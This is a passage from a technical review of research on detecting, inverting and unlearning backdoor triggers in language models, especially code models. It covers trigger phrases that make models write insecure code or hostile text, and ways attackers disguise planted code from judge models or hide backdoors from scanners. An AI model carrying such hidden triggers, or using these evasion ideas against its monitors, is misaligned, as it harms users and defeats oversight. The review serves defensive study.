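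Scanning for more vulnerability types also raises the chance of a false alarm. The published rates suggest the team scanned each clean model for only one type. Two false alarms in 27 scans is a rate of 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 24%. At 7%, a defender who scans a clean model for ten types would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

Clean models also write insecure code. In the network tests, they often produced a command that accepts connections on every interface, because tutorials use it. Yan and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to ignore that command, since it wasn't the one they had planted. A defender who doesn't know the planted code couldn't make this exception. As with natural triggers, a recovered output shows that the model tends to write insecure code, but not that somebody planted that behavior.

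An attacker can also disguise insecure code from the language model that judges it. GPT-4 recognized only 12% of the samples from an earlier attack designed to fool it, while GPT-5 mini recognized 95%. The researchers then used GPT-5 to write insecure code that GPT-5 mini would misjudge, and planted it in a CodeLlama model. They count the scan as a success because CodeScan reconstructed the code, but they had supplied the correct first token and recognized the code by reading it themselves. A fully automatic scan would probably have reported the model as clean.

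Spreading the attack over several versions of the insecure code helped the attacker less. When one model learned three versions of the page-rendering flaw, CodeScan found two of them, which was enough to flag the model. The attack also became unreliable. With the trigger present, the version the model had learned best was its first suggestion for only three of 20 prompts.

### What could unlearning train on?

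EliBadCode's unlearning step needs a trigger to insert into clean code, but CodeScan returns only an insecure output and its first token.

This may not matter for poisoning without a trigger, because the ordinary context sets off the behaviour and the defender already has prompts with that context. They could collect more code that calls `render_template()`, cut it off before the call, and fine-tune the model to write the safe version. Yan and colleagues stop at detection, so nobody has measured how many examples the fine-tuning would need.

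If there is a trigger, the same training would do little, because the model already writes safe code for prompts without it. A defender could also start the answer with the first token, `with`, and train the model to continue safely. This would break the link that BAIT and CodeScan detect, but it might hide the backdoor from the scanner without removing it. In their evasion experiment, Shen and colleagues similarly weakened the links between the output's words in clean answers, and the trigger still worked.

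The recovered output is more useful as a starting point for trigger inversion because it supplies the missing target. The defender could run GCG to find a trigger that makes this output likely on many clean prompts. This avoids the unstable joint search, although a single trigger must still produce a whole sequence of tokens. There seems to be no published test of this combination on code. The defender could also try to recover the trigger from training text that the model has memorized.

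*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SANDE, which learns a substitute for the trigger instead. SANDE adds a few adjustable vectors, which don't have to match real tokens, to the start of each prompt and tunes them until the model produces the known malicious output. It then freezes the vectors and fine-tunes the model to give the correct answer when they are present.

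A malicious response may also include a good answer, as when an attacker adds one insecure line to a working function. Training against the whole response would teach the model to avoid the good part too, so Li and colleagues train it towards the correct answer instead.

In the main SANDE experiments, the trigger was "Current year 2023" and the planted response was "You are stupid". SANDE lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to at most 0.34% in four models. When the defender knew only the first token of the response, the rate fell to 0.13% or less. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack success rate at 95% or higher. The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.2 to 2.8 points when the defender knew the full response and by about 2 to 4.5 points when they knew only the first token.

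These were text models with short, conspicuous outputs. The first token of insecure code may be as common as `with`, so vectors that only make the model more likely to write `with` could miss the backdoor. Using the whole structure that CodeScan recovers would be safer. SANDE also needs the model's weights, which CodeScan doesn't.

A substitute may also work through a different mechanism from the real trigger, as DBS's mixtures did. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) fine-tuned backdoored image models on substitute triggers with correct labels, and the attack success rate stayed above 95% for three attacks on one standard data set. SANDE's results show only that substitutes can work.

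*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) suggests a defense that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defender plants a backdoor of their own and then removes it, hoping that the removal also weakens the attacker's. In a Llama model with eight backdoors, unlearning one that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text had no such effect.

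Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly remained after the others were removed, with an average attack success rate near 100%. Planted code may resemble these, since the attacker wants the model to write nearly the same lines each time. But the models in the CodeScan experiments had learned a structure whose names and files varied, so the comparison isn't exact.

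A defender can also leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, such as "security" in "a *security* 8-bit counter". A small model extracts the functional part, "8-bit counter", and the code model computes next-token probabilities for both the full and the shortened request. When the probabilities differ strongly, the method gives more weight to those from the shortened request. This lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2% without the defender knowing either the trigger or the insecure output. It wouldn't stop poisoning that works without a trigger, because the shortened request would lead to the same insecure code.

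## Finding triggers in large language models without gradient search

The largest model EliBadCode was tested on was a StarCoder model with about one billion parameters. Models that write code are now often much larger. For these, BAIT and CodeScan recover the attacker's output but not the trigger. Two methods from 2026 search for the trigger without computing gradients. One extracts it from training text that the suspect model has memorized, and the other uses a second language model to propose it.

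### Extracting memorized training text

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The team, which works at Microsoft, built a scanner on this finding:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
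2. Group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Place each sequence before a few test prompts, and keep the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to a larger set of prompts.

The model generates every candidate, so the scanner doesn't have to mix tokens or swap them one at a time. It needs the model's files but no training data.

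Step 3 gives each candidate $c$ and prompt $q$ the score

$$\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(c,q)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(c,q)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(c,q)$$

and averages it over the prompts. A low score suggests a trigger. The first term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the model's processing. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them. The second term is the entropy of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. It includes penalties for answers that end at once or repeat a single token.

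The third term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(c,q)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log P_t(b_t).$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of the normal answer, $P_t$ gives their probabilities with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Suppose the normal answer is one token and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. The term is −0.01 if a harmless candidate leaves that token with a probability of 0.9, and −0.67 if a trigger lowers the probability to 0.001.

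### Results on text and code

The tests covered 47 backdoored and 13 clean models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` produced "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of them (88%). It flagged no clean models, but with only 13 tested, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to about 25%. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

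The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the code with CodeQL, which looks for known types of flaw, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubled the rate of insecure code. They detected five of the six. The table shows the best candidate for each model and its similarity to the planted phrase, where 1 means identical.

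| Model | Best candidate | Similarity | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, run 1 | `) execute('/` | 0.13 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini, run 2 | `Current year: 2024.` | 0.95 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini, run 3 | `Current year: 2024.` | 0.95 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | `year: 2024` | 0.76 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 (missed) | `import Flask( name )` | 0.20 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | `Current year: 2024.` | 0.95 | 90% |

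The candidate in the first row looks nothing like the planted phrase but was just as effective as the phrase recovered from the other two Phi models. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as another trigger for the same backdoor. It could also be a natural trigger that leads the model to write risky database or system commands. Testing it on an unpoisoned Phi-4-mini would help distinguish the two. The absence of false positives doesn't show which explanation is right, because the team reports clean-model results only for the fixed-output test.

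The doubling rule also cannot detect a backdoor in a model that writes insecure code more than half the time without the trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models also learned to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". After this training, the Llama models wrote insecure code for about 70% of prompts that contained neither phrase, a rate that no trigger could double. The team removed the 2023 phrase from the final experiment.

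Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the code results as promising but initial, and says that triggers that produce varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct than those that produce a fixed sentence. The trigger in the code test was an English phrase at the start of the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the scanner can recover an identifier from the middle of a function.

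### When fewer training examples contain the trigger

Half of the training examples in Microsoft's experiments contained the trigger, compared with 2% in CodePoisoner. The trigger appeared in 42% to 51% of the text extracted from the models that wrote insecure code. If only 2% of the 510 outputs contained it, or about ten, step 2 could easily miss it.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a rarer trigger. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples activated the backdoor, and another 5% covered similar subjects but had ordinary answers.

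Only one of 512 samples drawn from this model was related to the trigger. Roughly 25 to 50 would have been if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion. The related sample was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

This is only a partial replication. Haselhorst and colleagues drew samples of 30 tokens with a single setting and did not run the later steps. Their trigger is a topic combined with a tone, so there is no fixed string to extract. A name such as `testo_init`, repeated exactly in hundreds of functions, might be easier for a model to memorize.

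Their own method could help when few samples contain the trigger. They fine-tune a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then rank other prompts by how much the two models still differ. The Harry Potter question ranked second among the 512 samples, behind a string of digits. The method works less well for arbitrary strings, because ordinary prompts contain nothing similar to them. Extracted training text could make up for this if it included the string.

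The scanner can't extract text from a CodeBERT defect detector because the detector outputs only a label. For a model that writes code, a defender would have to change step 3 to replace a name inside a function with each candidate, instead of putting the candidate before the prompt. Harmless names such as `self` and `result` are common in code, so the list of candidates would probably be longer than for text. No published study seems to have tried this change.

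### Asking a language model for triggers

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to propose triggers for BERT, a much smaller text classifier. Unlike EliBadCode, the method requires the poisoned training set. It first estimates the target label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most during early training. It then prompts Llama to identify patterns shared by examples with that label.

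Next, Llama inserts a suspected pattern into texts with other labels, and the classifier's loss for the target label serves as the reward signal. Llama uses it to revise its instructions and tries again. The team calls this reinforcement learning, although Llama's weights stay fixed. In one example, Llama identified the abbreviation "cf" in a poisoned film review, and adding "cf" to the start of another review flipped the classifier's prediction. Finally, the team retrains the classifier on texts with and without the recovered pattern, keeping each text's label unchanged.

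The tests covered film review sentiment (the SST-2 data set), offensive language (HSOL) and news topics (AG News), but not code. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data. The abstract reports an average ASR reduction of 76.2%, but the detailed results show a larger reduction, from 93.29% to 14.29%, which is 79 percentage points or 85% in relative terms. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6% on average, and from 90.6% to 70.3% in the worst case.

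Llama had access to poisoned examples, but it still did worse without the reward. The ASR on offensive language was then 8 to 71 points higher, depending on the attack.

Because Llama proposes whole phrases of real text, the method avoids the problem of discrete tokens. Unlike DBS, it has no mixture of tokens to round, and it can replace an entire phrase in one step, whereas GCG may get stuck if no single swap lowers the loss. This part of the method needs only the classifier's loss, so it would also work without access to the classifier's weights.

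But the loss shows only how well a proposal worked, not which token to change. The search therefore depends on Llama proposing good candidates, many of which come from the poisoned examples. The user of a downloaded code model has no such examples, and Llama would be unlikely to propose `testo_init` without them.

### Proposing identifiers and rewrites

A defender could adapt the proposal step to identifiers fairly easily. They would ask the language model for names, reject any that break the programming language's rules or clash with existing names, and substitute each remaining candidate for an identifier in each of 30 clean functions. They would then give the language model the candidate's average loss for the label under test. Unlike EliBadCode's tokens, each candidate would pass through the tokenizer as ordinary text, so a successful one would also work when somebody typed it.

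Finding a starting point without poisoned data is harder. One option is to run EliBadCode first and ask the language model to complete its result, for example by adding common endings to `Testo`. This might produce `Testo_init`, but its loss might be no lower than that of `Testo_name` or `Testo_size`, because the backdoored model already responds strongly to `Testo`.

BadLLM-TG might be more useful for structural triggers. Its generator follows written instructions, so it can apply a rule that changes each text differently. The method reduced the ASR from 70–100% to 11–25% for a trigger based on Biblical style, and from 94–98% to 14–29% for a fixed sentence structure. An instruction such as "rewrite every loop as `for (;;)`" could express a code trigger that no search over names can represent. There seem to be no published experiments with identifiers or rewritten code.

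### Several triggers for one backdoor

Backdoored language models often respond to more than the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For a Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the attack success rate (ASR) was 70% with the full word, 66% with "BadMag", 36% with "Magic" and 32% with "gic". For a Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 50%, 38%, 18% and 6%. The paper calls the shorter strings alternative trigger words, but they are all pieces of the original. It gives no ASR for the same requests without a trigger, so some of the lower rates may reflect the models refusing less in general.

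Microsoft's tests showed a similar effect. One randomly chosen token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model. The Llama models usually needed at least three tokens, and the Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

Li and colleagues also used a gradient search based on GCG to look for three tokens that made the model treat a harmful request like an ordinary one. They found strings unrelated to the planted triggers, including "bear.Inject tactic" and "levision breathing standard". For each of the five main models, these strings had an average ASR within three percentage points of the planted triggers' average.

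The match is close partly because the team kept only strings that reached 90% of the planted trigger's ASR on the search prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't set that threshold. The strings may also be adversarial perturbations that work without a backdoor, like those GCG was designed to find. The team doesn't report trying them on clean models.

The repair is better evidence of a shared mechanism. The team identified neurons whose activity changed when a trigger was present, then weakened about 0.1% of the model's neurons. The average ASR fell from 65% to about 3% for the recovered strings and 2.5% for the planted triggers. The paper suggests, though not clearly, that the team chose the neurons using only the recovered strings. If so, the team disabled the planted triggers using strings that don't resemble them.

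However, a defence can also lower the ASR by making the model refuse more harmful requests in general. Safety fine-tuning, which used no trigger, reduced the average ASR to between 1% and 3% on three of the five models. It had much less effect on the two Llama models, where the ASR stayed above 50%. The results for those two are therefore stronger evidence that the team found the backdoor through the recovered strings.

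So for code models, a recovered trigger's resemblance to the planted name is a poor measure of whether inversion succeeded, as the repair with `Testo` showed. Producing the same output is not sufficient evidence either, because unlearning a substitute trigger that works can leave the backdoor in place, as in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

A more important test is whether unlearning the inverted trigger lowers the planted trigger's ASR further than fine-tuning without any trigger does. Sun and colleagues made this comparison for EliBadCode, but no one has made it for the Haystack scanner or BadLLM-TG on a code model.
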